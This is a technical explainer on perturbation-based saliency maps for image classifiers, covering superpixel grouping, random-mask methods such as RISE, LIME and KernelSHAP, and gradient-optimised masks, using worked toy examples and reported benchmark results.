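Superpixels follow the shapes and colours in an image rather than a fixed grid. SLIC, a common algorithm for making them, spaces centres evenly over the image and repeatedly assigns each pixel to a nearby centre of similar colour. With 50 superpixels, each covers about 1,000 pixels of a 224 by 224 photo. Hiding them one at a time takes 50 runs of the model, and hiding every pair takes 1,225.

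Fifty superpixels still allow $2^{50}$ masks, about 1.1 quadrillion. LIME, a widely used method, tries a random sample of them and fits a simple model to the outputs. Bansal and colleagues ran it with 500 and with 1,000 masks per photo.

SLIC computes superpixels from the image alone, so their borders are the same whichever classifier the map is meant to explain. When Bansal and colleagues reran LIME with other random seeds, the scores changed but the outlines in the maps stayed much the same, which they attributed to the fixed superpixels. If a map neatly traces a dog's ear, the outline may come entirely from SLIC, and the classifier might use only a few pixels inside it.

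LIME's users must also choose the number of superpixels. Bansal and colleagues found that varying it moved LIME's insertion scores 130.5 times as much as varying the random seed did. For each setting, they averaged the scores of all 1,735 photos and then measured how much these averages differed. Averaging over that many photos shrinks independent random errors by a factor of about 42, but a change in the number of superpixels can push many photos' scores in the same direction. The ratio therefore shows that the number of superpixels has a systematic effect, which testing more photos will not remove. It doesn't mean that a single map changes 130 times as much, because the seed still mattered on a single photo, where the insertion score had a standard deviation of about 0.04 across seeds.

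### Searching from coarse to fine

*Believe The HiPe* (Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison, 2021) uses several patch sizes. Its method, Hierarchical Perturbation, first hides large overlapping squares, filling each with its own average colour. If the output falls, the method adds the drop to that part of the map. It then continues with squares half as wide, but only where the map reaches at least the midpoint between its lowest and highest values.

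On a 224 by 224 photo, these rules give three rounds, with squares 56, 28 and 14 pixels wide. The rounds contain at most 49, 225 and 961 squares, or 1,235 in total, but fewer if the method discards some areas early. The table compares this with the other approaches and excludes the one run on the original photo that they all need.

| Method on a 224 by 224 photo | Model runs |
|---|---|
| Occlusion, 29-pixel patch, stride 1 | 38,416 |
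| Occlusion, 29-pixel patch, stride 3 | 4,356 |
| Occlusion, 32-pixel patches without overlap | 49 |
| 50 superpixels, one at a time | 50 |
| 50 superpixels, every pair | 1,225 |
| 50 superpixels, random masks (LIME) | 500 or 1,000 in the 2020 tests |
| Hierarchical Perturbation | at most 1,235 |

In tests on ResNet-50 with photos from the COCO dataset, Cooper and colleagues' method took 0.94 seconds per photo, against 25.87 for RISE, which averages over thousands of random masks. Its average insertion score was slightly better than that of RISE (0.68 against 0.65) and its average deletion score slightly worse (0.43 against 0.40).

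Discarding a large square is safe if its effect is the sum of the effects of its parts and none of the parts raises the output when hidden. Cooper and colleagues demonstrate the method on artificial data with a model that simply adds up its input, which is the ideal case. In a real classifier, a square can contain evidence for the class and evidence against it. Hiding both may leave the output unchanged, so the method may never examine the parts.

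The method can also miss evidence that is split between two places, because it hides only one square at a time. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a kitchen, where hiding the microwave and the oven together could change a prediction by more than the sum of the changes from hiding each one alone. Smaller squares don't help, since no single square covers both appliances.

### What grouping does to the five-region model

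The photo of the two dogs shows how much a saliency map depends on how the pixels are grouped. Regions A and B make up one dog's face, C and D make up the other's, and E is the grass. The model outputs 1 only if the mask keeps a whole face. Hiding any one region leaves at least one face complete, so occlusion with a patch the size of one region gives a blank map.

Now suppose the dogs stand cheek to cheek, and one superpixel covers A and C while another covers B and D. With E, there are three units and only eight masks, so a method can try them all. Keeping AC or BD alone scores 0, and adding E to either raises the score only to 0.3. The smallest sufficient set is now AC together with BD, which makes all four face regions look necessary when two are enough.

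| Units | Smallest sufficient set | Drop from hiding one unit |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | AB or CD | 0 for every unit |
| AC, BD, E | ABCD | 0.7 for AC, 0.7 for BD, 0 for E |
| AB, CD, E | AB or CD | 0 for every unit |

The search error, as defined here, is zero in all three rows because it compares masks made of the same regions. The statement "ABCD is the smallest sufficient set of these units" is true, but it would be false as a claim about the photo in general.

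The grouping also changes how the model seems to use evidence. Either face, AB or CD, is enough for a high score. With AC and BD as units, however, hiding either one removes most of the score, which wrongly suggests that the image contains no redundant evidence. With AB and CD as units, the preservation game gives the right answer, but hiding the units one at a time produces a blank map.

Coarse-to-fine search does not solve the problem in this example. If its first squares cover AC and BD, hiding each square produces a drop of 0.7, so the search divides both. Hiding A, B, C or D alone then changes nothing, so the map keeps the two large squares. If the first squares cover AB and CD instead, the first round finds no drop.

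If keeping more of the image never lowers the score, grouping can enlarge the answer by at most a factor of $g$, the largest number of regions in any unit. When the true smallest set has $k$ regions, the units that overlap it are sufficient and contain at most $kg$ regions. The grouping into AC and BD reaches this limit, with $2 \times 2 = 4$. On a photo with 50 superpixels, ten decisive pixels in ten different superpixels would appear as about 10,000 pixels, a fifth of the picture.

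### When the units are too small for the search

Small units can also mislead a search. In the five-region model, greedy search, which adds one region at a time, starts with E because A, B, C and D each score 0 alone. Adding any one of them to E still doesn't raise the score, so there is no basis for choosing B after A. With AB and CD as units, the search would pick a whole face first and score 1.

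*PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem on real photos. Greedy search retests every remaining region after each addition. PhaseWin, a faster version, tests them all only at the start of each phase, sets aside the weak ones and works mainly through the strongest. If superpixels cut the evidence into fragments, a fragment may score poorly at first and become decisive only after others have been added. Greedy search detects this change when it retests the fragment, but PhaseWin may not add the fragment until late.

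Of 27,000 explanations, 13.1 percent accounted for more than half of greedy search's total advantage over PhaseWin in insertion score. In the three cases with the largest gaps, using fewer and larger superpixels brought PhaseWin close to greedy search. The *PhaseWin* study concludes that the original partition caused the gaps by breaking up noisy evidence.

Three cases are weak evidence for this, especially because they are the three most extreme of 27,000, and almost any new partition would probably narrow the gap in such cases. A stronger test would also try different partitions with the same number of superpixels. Calling the fragments noise doesn't make them irrelevant to a faithful map, since the classifier responded to them and greedy search found them. Larger superpixels make the two searches agree, partly because neither search can show the fragments separately any more.

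Gu and colleagues ran greedy search on Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects described in words, with 50 and with 100 regions per image. Using 100 smaller regions improved the average insertion score from 0.520 to 0.546 on COCO photos and from 0.341 to 0.370 on photos of rarer objects, with almost no change in the deletion score. It also took about four times as many model runs, roughly 10,100 per image instead of 2,550.

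If every large unit is made up of whole small ones, any mask of large units is also a mask of small ones. The best mask of small units is therefore at least as good as the best mask of large units with the same area. If a search over the large units finds a better mask than a search over the small ones, the second search has missed that mask. This inference is less certain with SLIC superpixels, because SLIC draws new borders when the number of superpixels changes, so the large ones may not be made up of whole small ones.

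Whether larger groups help also depends on the model. To find a better starting point for greedy search, Gu and colleagues combined 64 superpixels into about 16 groups, tested the groups and the most promising pairs, and then continued with single superpixels. This start produced the improvement mentioned earlier on a version of CLIP, but on ResNet-101 it slightly lowered the insertion score, from 0.841 to 0.839. Gu and colleagues suggest that the CLIP model may favour larger units of evidence, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

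Another possible explanation is that models combine evidence in different ways. *PhaseWin* plots the scores of two detectors on the same image as greedy search reveals more of it. Grounding DINO's score mostly rose fast and then levelled off, as expected if the regions duplicate each other's evidence. Florence-2's score rose slowly and then faster, which suggests that its regions work only in combination. Larger units should help a model that behaves like Florence-2, because they reveal the necessary parts together, but for one that behaves like Grounding DINO they mostly add duplicates. One image is not enough to establish this for either detector.

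### What larger units justify

The usual argument for larger units is that people think in terms of ears, wheels and spoons, and that a single pixel means nothing to them. Some methods go beyond superpixels and use regions that a segmentation model has identified as objects or their parts. Larger units also average out noise. Suppose hiding any one of 25 pixels lowers the output by the same small amount, plus a random disturbance of its own. Hiding all 25 multiplies the real effect by 25 but the typical disturbance only by 5, so the effect is easier to detect because it is five times larger relative to the noise.

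A claim about a whole unit, such as "greying out this superpixel lowers the score by 0.3", is just as true as a claim about one pixel and far more useful. When the number of model runs is limited, a rough map of 50 units may also be more reliable than a detailed map, which would need more runs.

But the averaging argument depends on the effects within a unit adding up and having the same sign. If one half of a superpixel raises the score by 0.4 and the other half lowers it by 0.4, the unit's measured effect is 0, and averaging removes two real effects along with the noise. The mistake with AC and BD would recur every time the test was repeated, because noise doesn't cause it.

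The fact that people find a unit meaningful is also not evidence that the model uses it. A classifier may respond to the edge between two objects or to a texture that spans several objects, and object-shaped units would split both.

A map made of large units can therefore show that certain units are sufficient, but not that everything inside them is needed. Sometimes a few model runs are enough to check whether every region is needed, by removing regions one at a time. In the dog photo, a search that starts from ABCD can remove A and B but has to keep C and D. These four runs show that the model does not need all four regions.

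## Sampling random masks and averaging

RISE, LIME and KernelSHAP run the model on a few thousand random masks and turn the outputs into one score per region. They differ in how they sample the masks and combine the outputs.

### From masks to scores

RISE takes an average. If $M_1, \dots, M_N$ are the random masks and $p$ is the probability that a mask keeps a given region, the score of region $i$ is

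$$s_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f(x_{M_k})\, M_k(i).$$

With yes/no masks, the sum adds up the outputs for the masks that keep region $i$, and $Np$ is the expected number of such masks. The score therefore estimates the model's mean output when region $i$ is visible. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a 7 by 7 grid and keep each cell with probability 0.5. They enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 pixels and crop it to 224 by 224 at a random offset, so the cell borders vary between masks. The smoothing creates values between 0 and 1, and Covert and colleagues note that the score is exactly a mean output only if one ignores this step. The usual number of masks is 4,000 for the classifier VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50.

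LIME fits a linear formula, $g(m) = w_0 + \sum_i w_i m_i$, to the outputs. It chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} \pi(M_k)\,\big(f(x_{M_k}) - g(M_k)\big)^2 + \Omega(g),$$

and $w_i$ becomes the score of region $i$. The weight $\pi$ is larger for masks that leave the image closer to the original, and the penalty $\Omega$ favours simple formulas. On images, each superpixel stays or goes with equal probability. The default settings, which Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe, are 50 superpixels and 1,000 masks.

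KernelSHAP fits the same kind of formula without the penalty. For a mask that keeps $|m|$ of $d$ regions, its weight is

$$\pi(m) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|m|}\,|m|\,(d-|m|)}.$$

The full and the empty mask have infinite weight, so the formula must match the model exactly on both. Sarpong and Commey explain that with these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit includes all masks. With 50 regions, the masks that keep a single region have about 13 times as much total weight as those that keep 25. LIME almost never draws single-region masks, since about 97 percent of its masks keep 18 to 32 of 50 superpixels. For $d$ regions, the standard KernelSHAP software uses $2d + 2{,}048$ masks by default, or 2,148 for 50 regions.

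### Sampling error

An average over a few thousand masks differs by chance from the average over all of them. Suppose 2,000 masks keep a given cell and the outputs for these masks have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of the cell's mean, which is the typical size of the chance error, is then

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{2000}} \approx 0.0067.$$

Halving the standard error of the mean takes four times as many masks. The standard error does not depend on the number of possible masks, so for the same spread of outputs, a mean over 2,000 masks is just as precise with 150 regions as with 49.

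RISE adds an avoidable error because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep a cell, $Np$, instead of the actual number. If 2,040 masks keep a cell when the expected number is 2,000, its score comes out 2 percent too high. For outputs that average 0.6, this raises the standard error from 0.0067 to 0.0116. Dividing by the actual number would require no extra model runs. *GeoXplain* (Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues, 2026) adapted RISE to explain the forecasts of the weather model Aurora, and replaced the average with the slope of a regression of the output on the mask. For binary masks, the slope is the mean output when the region is visible minus the mean output when it is hidden. Using the slope removes the counting error and gives a region with no effect a score of 0, apart from noise.

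Rescaling a heatmap can make chance errors look important. Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. If none of 49 cells had any effect, their scores would still typically span a range of about 0.03 by chance, and rescaling would stretch that range into bright and dark areas. An error bar for each cell would show that these differences could be due to chance, and it can be computed without running the model again.

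### How much maps change from run to run

The simplest test for sampling error is to repeat a method with a different random seed. In 2020, Bansal and colleagues did this with LIME and compared the maps by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The average SSIM was 0.56 for ResNet-50 and 0.59 for GoogLeNet. Maps also changed when the number of masks rose from 500 to 1,000. Some of that change must be sampling error, because the larger run includes masks the smaller one lacks.

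Agarwal and Nguyen ran LIME five times per photo, with 500 masks each time, on 1,000 photos from ImageNet and 1,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes. They replaced the masked regions with either grey or inpainted content. The table gives the average SSIM and the average rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank all pixels in the same order and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Photos | Superpixels | SSIM, grey | Rank correlation, grey | SSIM, inpainted | Rank correlation, inpainted |
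|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 50 | 0.553 | 0.573 | 0.647 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet | 150 | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.371 | 0.379 |
| Places365 | 50 | 0.392 | 0.594 | 0.498 | 0.722 |
| Places365 | 150 | 0.118 | 0.201 | 0.312 | 0.511 |

With 150 grey superpixels, two runs on the same photo hardly agree on which parts matter. Agarwal and Nguyen attribute this partly to sampling few of the $2^S$ possible masks, where $S$ is the number of superpixels. But the precision of an average does not depend on how many masks are possible. A more likely reason is that each small superpixel has a small effect, while the noise stays about the same.

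A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each map consists of the same true scores plus independent noise whose variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. The correlation between two maps is then

$$r = \frac{N}{N+c},$$

where $c$ is the number of masks at which the noise varies as much as the true scores do. A correlation of 0.573 with 500 masks gives a $c$ of about 373. If each superpixel is cut into three and its effect splits evenly, the variance of the true scores falls to a ninth and $c$ becomes nine times as large. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.13 for 150 superpixels, close to the measured 0.155. Judging by the measured values, a correlation of 0.9 would take about 3,400 masks with 50 superpixels and 24,500 with 150. These are only estimates, since the formula describes ordinary correlation and LIME's fit is not a plain average.

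The maps also depend on what replaces the masked superpixels. For about a fifth of 100,000 photos with random superpixels greyed out, the classifier's top label was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). The score for the original class was often near zero whichever superpixels were grey, so such masks reveal little about the importance of any superpixel. Inpainting the masked superpixels instead of greying them out made the maps more consistent in every row of the table.

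The evidence on how consistent RISE is between runs looks contradictory. Brunke and colleagues ran it three times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photos, with 32,768 masks per run, and counted only 389 photos as converged. But in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) used the same type of classifier, ResNet-50, on 50,000 photos and measured an average SSIM of 0.9996 between runs of 8,000 masks.

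The two results depend heavily on how each study measured agreement. Brunke and colleagues required the distance between maps to be below a threshold, which they set at the peak of the distribution of distances for 1,000 photos. Many photos were therefore bound to fail, and the 389 successes depend on that choice of threshold. SSIM may overstate agreement, because RISE's maps are smooth and share a large constant, which can make them look alike even if their finer details differ.

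High agreement between runs is also easy to achieve with uninformative maps. Sakowicz points out that if every mask kept the whole image, the first mask would produce the final map, which would contain no information about where the evidence is. In his experiments, blurring the masks more strongly improved agreement between runs but tended to worsen the insertion and deletion scores.

Averaging scores over many photos hides how much the map for a single photo varies between runs. Petsiuk and colleagues reported an average insertion score of 0.7267 for ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of only 0.0006 over three runs, but that standard deviation doesn't measure the variation in any one photo's map.

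The newest measurements come from Koprolin and colleagues, who compared the weather model's maps from independent sets of masks on a grid of 18 by 36 cells. The average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. Fitting the formula above to the value at 1,024 masks gives a $c$ of about 480, which correctly predicts 0.06 at 32 masks. Reaching 0.95 would then take about 9,200 masks. Koprolin and colleagues call their results preliminary, and forecasts may behave differently from photo classifications.

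They also measured how well a single run correlated with itself. The correlation reached 1.00 at 1,024 masks, apparently because the last comparison was between the final map and itself. Someone watching only that run could conclude the map was finished, although a second run would have given a noticeably different one.

### How many masks are enough

Cooper and colleagues argue that nobody can know beforehand how many masks RISE needs for a faithful map. They say that larger images need more masks, as do images with several important regions of different sizes. This is partly why they propose their coarse-to-fine search.

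Because a class probability lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample mean is likely to be from the true mean. This makes it possible to calculate in advance how many masks will guarantee a given precision, whatever the model. To guarantee a 95 percent chance that the means of all 49 cells are within 0.02 of their true values, about 9,500 masks must keep each cell, which takes about 19,000 masks in total. But nobody knows in advance whether 0.02 is precise enough. If the true means differ by only 0.005, reducing the errors to that size takes 16 times as many masks, or about 300,000.

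Another option is to compute the standard errors during the run and stop once they are small compared with the differences between cells. This usually works but can fail if the informative masks are rare. Suppose a model recognises an object only when 15 particular cells are all visible, and otherwise outputs 0. A mask that keeps each cell half the time shows all 15 once in 32,768 draws on average, so a run of 4,000 masks has an 89 percent chance of never showing them together. In that case every output and estimated error is 0, and the blank map appears to have converged.

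Keeping each cell with probability $p = 0.9$ would solve the problem in this example, because about one mask in five would show all 15 cells. Other images need a lower $p$. For a photo of goldfish, Brunke and colleagues found that the maps from three runs still differed widely after 32,768 masks at $p = 0.5$ but converged at $p = 0.1$. However, changing $p$ also changes the average that the method estimates.

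### What more masks cannot fix

Even with an unlimited budget and no sampling error, the map could still mislead, because one number per region cannot express how regions work together (summary error).

The five-region model outputs 1 if a complete pair (AB or CD) is visible, otherwise 0.3 if E is visible, and 0 if not. Suppose each random mask keeps each region independently with probability 1/2. When A is visible, the chance that a complete pair is visible is 5/8, and the output averages 0.15 over the remaining 3/8 of the masks. The mean output over masks that show A is therefore $0.625 + 0.375 \times 0.15 = 0.681$, and B, C and D have the same mean. For E, the mean is $0.4375 + 0.5625 \times 0.3 = 0.606$.

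| Score, with unlimited masks | A, B, C and D | E | A region with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.681 | 0.606 | 0.522 |
| LIME, equal weights and no penalty | 0.319 | 0.169 | 0 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.210 | 0.160 | 0 |
| Sobol, alone | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Sobol, total | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0 |

All the methods rank E below the other four regions, which is correct in that E belongs to neither of the smallest sufficient sets. Testing regions one at a time got this ranking wrong. But none of the maps shows that A needs B, or that either pair is enough without the other. If the model needed A with C or B with D instead, every number in the table would be the same.

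The best linear formula LIME can fit is $-0.2 + 0.319(a+b+c+d) + 0.169e$, where each letter is 1 if the mask keeps that region and 0 otherwise. It predicts 0.44 for both AB and AC, although the model outputs 1 for AB and 0 for AC. It accounts for 57 percent of the variance in the model's output. The other 43 percent comes from interactions between regions, which the formula leaves out. A model that computed this formula would have the same RISE and LIME maps.

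The two kinds of error can also combine. Since A, B, C and D have equal true scores, sampling noise alone determines which two rank highest in a given run. Four of the six pairs are not sufficient, and sampling more masks doesn't break the tie.

Sobol attribution, the source of the last two rows, measures how much of the output's variance over random masks is due to each region:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid m_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad T_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid m_{\text{others}})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

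$S_i$ is the share that region $i$ explains alone, and $T_i$ also includes its interactions with other regions. For region A, $S_A$ is 0.13 and $T_A$ is 0.37, so most of its effect comes from interactions, but we can't tell from these two values that it interacts with B.

HSIC attribution uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a general measure of statistical dependence, to score how much the whole distribution of outputs changes when a region is visible, even if the mean stays the same. For example, if the output is always 0.5 when a region is hidden, and 0 or 1 with equal chance when it is visible, RISE gives the region the same score as an irrelevant one. HSIC attribution detects the effect, but it still gives each region a single number.

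The sampled masks contain more information than these scores, and extracting it requires no further model runs. In the five-region model, the mean output is 1 for masks that keep both A and B and for masks that keep both C and D. For every other pair among these four regions, the mean is 0.79. About 1,000 of 4,000 masks keep any given pair, so with a standard deviation of 0.3 the standard error is below 0.01 and the difference is easy to see.

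Sampling can therefore reveal interactions if the summary includes terms for them. Sarpong and Commey describe the Shapley–Taylor index, which extends Shapley values to pairs. But a formula with 49 regions and all their pairs has 1,226 coefficients, more than LIME's default of 1,000 masks can determine without further assumptions. The same limit applies to language models, where the regions are words and a 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 pairs.

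### The question an average answers

Defenders of these methods can reply that summary error is an error only if the reader wanted something other than the summary. RISE estimates the output to expect when a given region is visible and the other visible regions are chosen at random, not the smallest sufficient set. That estimate is reasonable to want for a classifier that will see partly covered objects. LIME fits the simple additive formula that best predicts the model's output on masked versions of the image, and KernelSHAP estimates how much each region adds on average when regions appear in a random order.

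This reply is sound, and it means that a RISE map can be perfectly faithful as an average but useless for finding a sufficient pair. But the average depends on the mask distribution. In the five-region model, if each region stays visible with probability $p = 0.25$, A to D average 0.350 and E averages 0.385, so E moves to the top. The order switches at exactly $p = 0.3$. When few regions are visible, complete pairs are rare and the modest evidence in E counts for more. Both rankings are correct for their own $p$, so readers need to know $p$ to tell which average a heatmap shows.

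Sakowicz found a similar effect in a photo of a bull mastiff. The dog's eyes and snout were among the lowest-scoring parts of the map when the masks kept most of the image, but not when the masks kept less. His explanation is that a short-faced dog's eyes and snout also support "pug" and "Shih-Tzu", and the classifier's probabilities must add up to 1. Showing the face therefore mainly helps the competing breeds when most of the dog is already in view, but helps the classifier recognise the dog at all when little else is.

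The map also depends on what replaces the masked pixels. Brunke and colleagues compared several replacements, including black, grey, white and blurred images, using only photos whose maps had converged. In one photo of a bird, the map highlighted the left wing with one replacement and the feet with another. Sampling more masks would not have made the two maps agree, because each estimated a different average.

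## Optimising a continuous mask by gradient descent

Gradient methods search directly for one good mask, whereas averages over random masks don't reveal which small set of regions is sufficient. They let every mask value vary between 0 and 1, so that a mask can partly hide a region and the model's output changes smoothly with the mask. This is called a continuous relaxation of the yes/no problem. A single backward pass through the network then computes how the output would respond to a small change in each mask value. The method moves all the values slightly in the direction that improves its objective and repeats this a few hundred times. Unlike sampling, it needs access to the network's gradients.

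### The loss in Meaningful Perturbations

The method that Fong and Vedaldi introduced in 2017, Meaningful Perturbations, plays the deletion game. It looks for the mask $m$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \sum_u \big(1 - m(u)\big) \;+\; \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta \;+\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f(\Phi(x_\tau, m))\big].$$

The first term is a sparsity penalty, which adds $\lambda_1 = 0.0001$ for each mask value that falls from 1 to 0. The middle term is a smoothness penalty on the differences between neighbouring mask values, with $\lambda_2 = 0.01$ and $\beta = 3$. The last term is the class probability after masking. $\Phi$ blurs the image more strongly where the mask is lower, and $x_\tau$ is the image after a small random shift.

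The mask has only 28 by 28 values. The method enlarges it eightfold to cover a 224 by 224 photo and blurs the result. The penalty for hiding the whole photo is 784 × 0.0001, or about 0.08, which is small compared with a class probability near 1. A sharp step from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring cells adds a penalty of 0.01, as much as hiding 100 cells. Splitting that step into two half-steps cuts its penalty to a quarter, because $2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.25$. The optimisation therefore favours gradual slopes over sharp borders.

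The random shift, or jitter, moves the image by up to 3 pixels relative to the mask at each step, so a mask that works only when aligned exactly with certain pixels stops working. Fong and Vedaldi run 300 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent.

Anyone can test the result by editing the image. For a photo of a truck, a gradient-based method highlighted the back bumper, but hiding a boxed region there raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. Hiding a region that Fong and Vedaldi boxed using their own mask lowered the score sharply.

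### A fixed area instead of a penalty

The three terms of this loss are in different units. Doubling $\lambda_1$ gives a different mask, and nothing in the method says which of the two is right. The 2019 method Extremal Perturbations, by Fong and colleagues, therefore fixes the area in advance. For a fraction $a$ of the image, it looks for

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m \in \mathcal{M},\ |m| = an} f(x_m),$$

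where $n$ is the number of pixels and $\mathcal{M}$ is a family of smooth masks.

The method enforces the area by sorting the mask values and comparing them with a list of $(1-a)n$ zeros followed by $an$ ones. The penalty is the sum of squared differences, with a weight so large that the optimiser has to meet the target almost exactly. For example, with four values and a target area of one half, the mask (0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9) has a penalty of 0.22. The mask (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has a penalty of 1 even though its total is exactly right, so the penalty also discourages half-transparent masks.

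Smoothness comes from the way the method builds a mask. It starts from a coarser auxiliary mask $\bar m$ and computes

$$m(u) = \max_v\, k(u - v)\, \bar m(v),$$

where $k$ is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and fades outwards. Ordinary blurring would average a lone 1 with the zeros around it and leave a faint smudge. The maximum keeps the 1, and Fong and colleagues prove that the finished mask never changes faster than the bump does. In practice they use a softened maximum, because the exact one passes gradients to too few values.

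The optimiser starts from a fully kept image and takes 1,600 steps for each of six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent. The method reports the smallest of the six masks that reaches the chosen output. If it reports 20 percent, the mask it found at 10 percent fell short, but a better 10 percent mask may exist. A 15 percent mask might also be enough, but the method doesn't test that area.

### Local optima

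Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a very different mask would be better. The five-region model, where keeping AB or CD scores 1 and keeping only E scores 0.3, shows how this happens. Letting each letter take any value from 0 to 1 gives the multilinear relaxation,

$$f(m) = 1 - (1 - ab)(1 - cd)(1 - 0.3e).$$

This is the expected score if a mask keeps each region independently, with the letter's value as the probability. The derivative with respect to $a$ is $b(1 - cd)(1 - 0.3e)$, and the derivative with respect to $e$ is $0.3(1 - ab)(1 - cd)$. All five derivatives are zero when every letter is 1, so the gradient at the fully kept image contains no information about which regions matter.

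Suppose the optimiser plays the preservation game by minimising $0.1(a+b+c+d+e) - f(m)$. The result then depends on the starting mask:

| Starting mask | Final mask | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything kept | A, B, C and D at 0.95, E at 0 | 0.99 | −0.61 |
| Everything hidden | E | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Random | almost always AB or CD | 1.00 | −0.80 |

If the search starts from the fully kept image, the penalty first lowers all five values equally. A, B, C and D have identical gradients at every step, so the optimiser never favours one face over the other. If it starts from the fully hidden image, only E has a positive gradient. The search keeps E and stops, since adding any single face region gains nothing. A random start breaks the tie, so the face shown in the map depends on chance. Someone else who runs the same method on the same image may get the other face, and both maps would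 be correct.

The exact tie is specific to the toy model, but near-zero gradients are a well-known problem in real classifiers. When a network gives a class a probability close to 1, small changes to the image barely affect its output.

I-GOS, a method that Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) describe in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, looks further ahead. It also plays the deletion game. There, one solution is known if area doesn't matter: blur the whole image. Instead of the gradient at the current mask $M$, I-GOS averages gradients along the straight line from the fully blurred image to that mask:

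$$\nabla^{IG} f(M) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial f\big(\Phi(x, \tfrac{s}{S} M)\big)}{\partial M},$$

usually with $S = 20$. The penalties keep their ordinary gradients. At each step, the method tries a large move and shrinks it until the loss falls by enough.

At the fully kept image of the five-region model, this average is about 0.108 for each face region and 0.05 for E, so the search no longer stalls. Without the factor $s/S$ that comes from differentiating through the scaled mask, and with very fine steps, the averages would be the regions' Shapley values, 0.21 and 0.16. The smallest deletion removes one half of each face, but A, B, C and D still have equal averages, so the optimiser cannot use them to choose which half to remove.

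On real photos, Qi and colleagues measured how far the older search fell short. They ran both optimisers on the same loss, with 28 by 28 masks and the classifier VGG19:

| Penalty weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ | Loss, Meaningful Perturbations | Loss, I-GOS | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.2 | 0.335 | 0.224 | 0.111 |
| 0.1, 2 | 0.486 | 0.374 | 0.112 |
| 1, 20 | 0.679 | 0.610 | 0.070 |

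Because the objective is the same in each row, the average search error of Meaningful Perturbations was at least the difference in the last column. I-GOS also needed only about 13 steps, and at full resolution on ResNet-50 it took 6 seconds per photo, compared with 17 for Meaningful Perturbations. The search error of I-GOS is unknown, but Qi and colleagues report that it too sometimes stops at a local optimum. They say it usually works badly when the classifier is wrong or has a confidence below 0.01, which makes its maps less useful for investigating the classifier's mistakes.

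With the weakest penalties, I-GOS cut the loss by a third, but the insertion score rose only from 0.534 to 0.542 (higher is better). The loss rewards removing evidence, whereas insertion measures whether the highlighted evidence is sufficient.

The successor, *iGOS++* (2020), optimises for both, using one mask for deletion and one for insertion and multiplying them to get the final map. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* reports that the insertion score rose from 59 to 72 percent at resolutions of 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. Part of this gain is expected, since the method optimises nearly the same quantity that the test measures. The finer maps were still useful for examining a classifier for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They sometimes highlighted printed characters on the image, where the coarse maps of Grad-CAM marked only the chest area.

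### The starting mask and the stopping time

Meaningful Perturbations starts from the smallest circle in the middle of the photo that, when blurred, produces 99 percent of the score drop from blurring the whole photo. Bansal and colleagues point out that this strongly biases the result. Most ImageNet photos have their object near the centre, so even an optimiser that hardly changed the circle would produce a plausible map. Repeated runs may also agree simply because they start from the same circle.

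When the search started from random masks, maps of the same photo had an average SSIM of 0.74 for GoogLeNet and 0.72 for ResNet-50. The insertion scores for a single photo had standard deviations of about 0.04 and 0.06 respectively. For versions of the two classifiers trained to resist small changes to pixels, the SSIM was about 0.95. Searches on these versions also converged within about ten steps, so the instability depends on the model as well as the optimiser.

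The stopping time matters because the mask may never settle. In a 450-step run on a photo of a studio couch, the ResNet-50 mask looked stable at step 209, was noisy at steps 289, 309 and 319, looked stable again at 379 and 409, and was noisy at 449. By default, the search stops at step 300. Returning the mask with the lowest loss, instead of the last one, would make the choice less arbitrary, though the jitter adds some noise to each loss measurement.

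Bansal and colleagues found that changing the number of steps moved the average insertion score 74 times as much as changing the random seed did, and that changing the blur radius moved it 16.6 times as much. As with LIME's superpixels, these ratios describe systematic shifts and don't apply to a single map. They tried 10, 150, 300 and 450 steps. On an ordinary classifier, a mask is barely optimised after only 10 steps, so some of the factor of 74 must come from comparing unfinished searches with finished ones. Changing the blur radius, by contrast, changes the replacement and therefore the question being asked.

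The newer optimisers still depend on where they start. *SSplain* (2025) explains a classifier for retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature babies. By default, it starts each mask value in proportion to the brightness of its pixel. Starting from a uniform mask gave less sparse and less smooth maps, even with 400 iterations instead of 50. The drawback of starting from brightness is that bright structures in the photo are in the mask before the classifier has influenced it.

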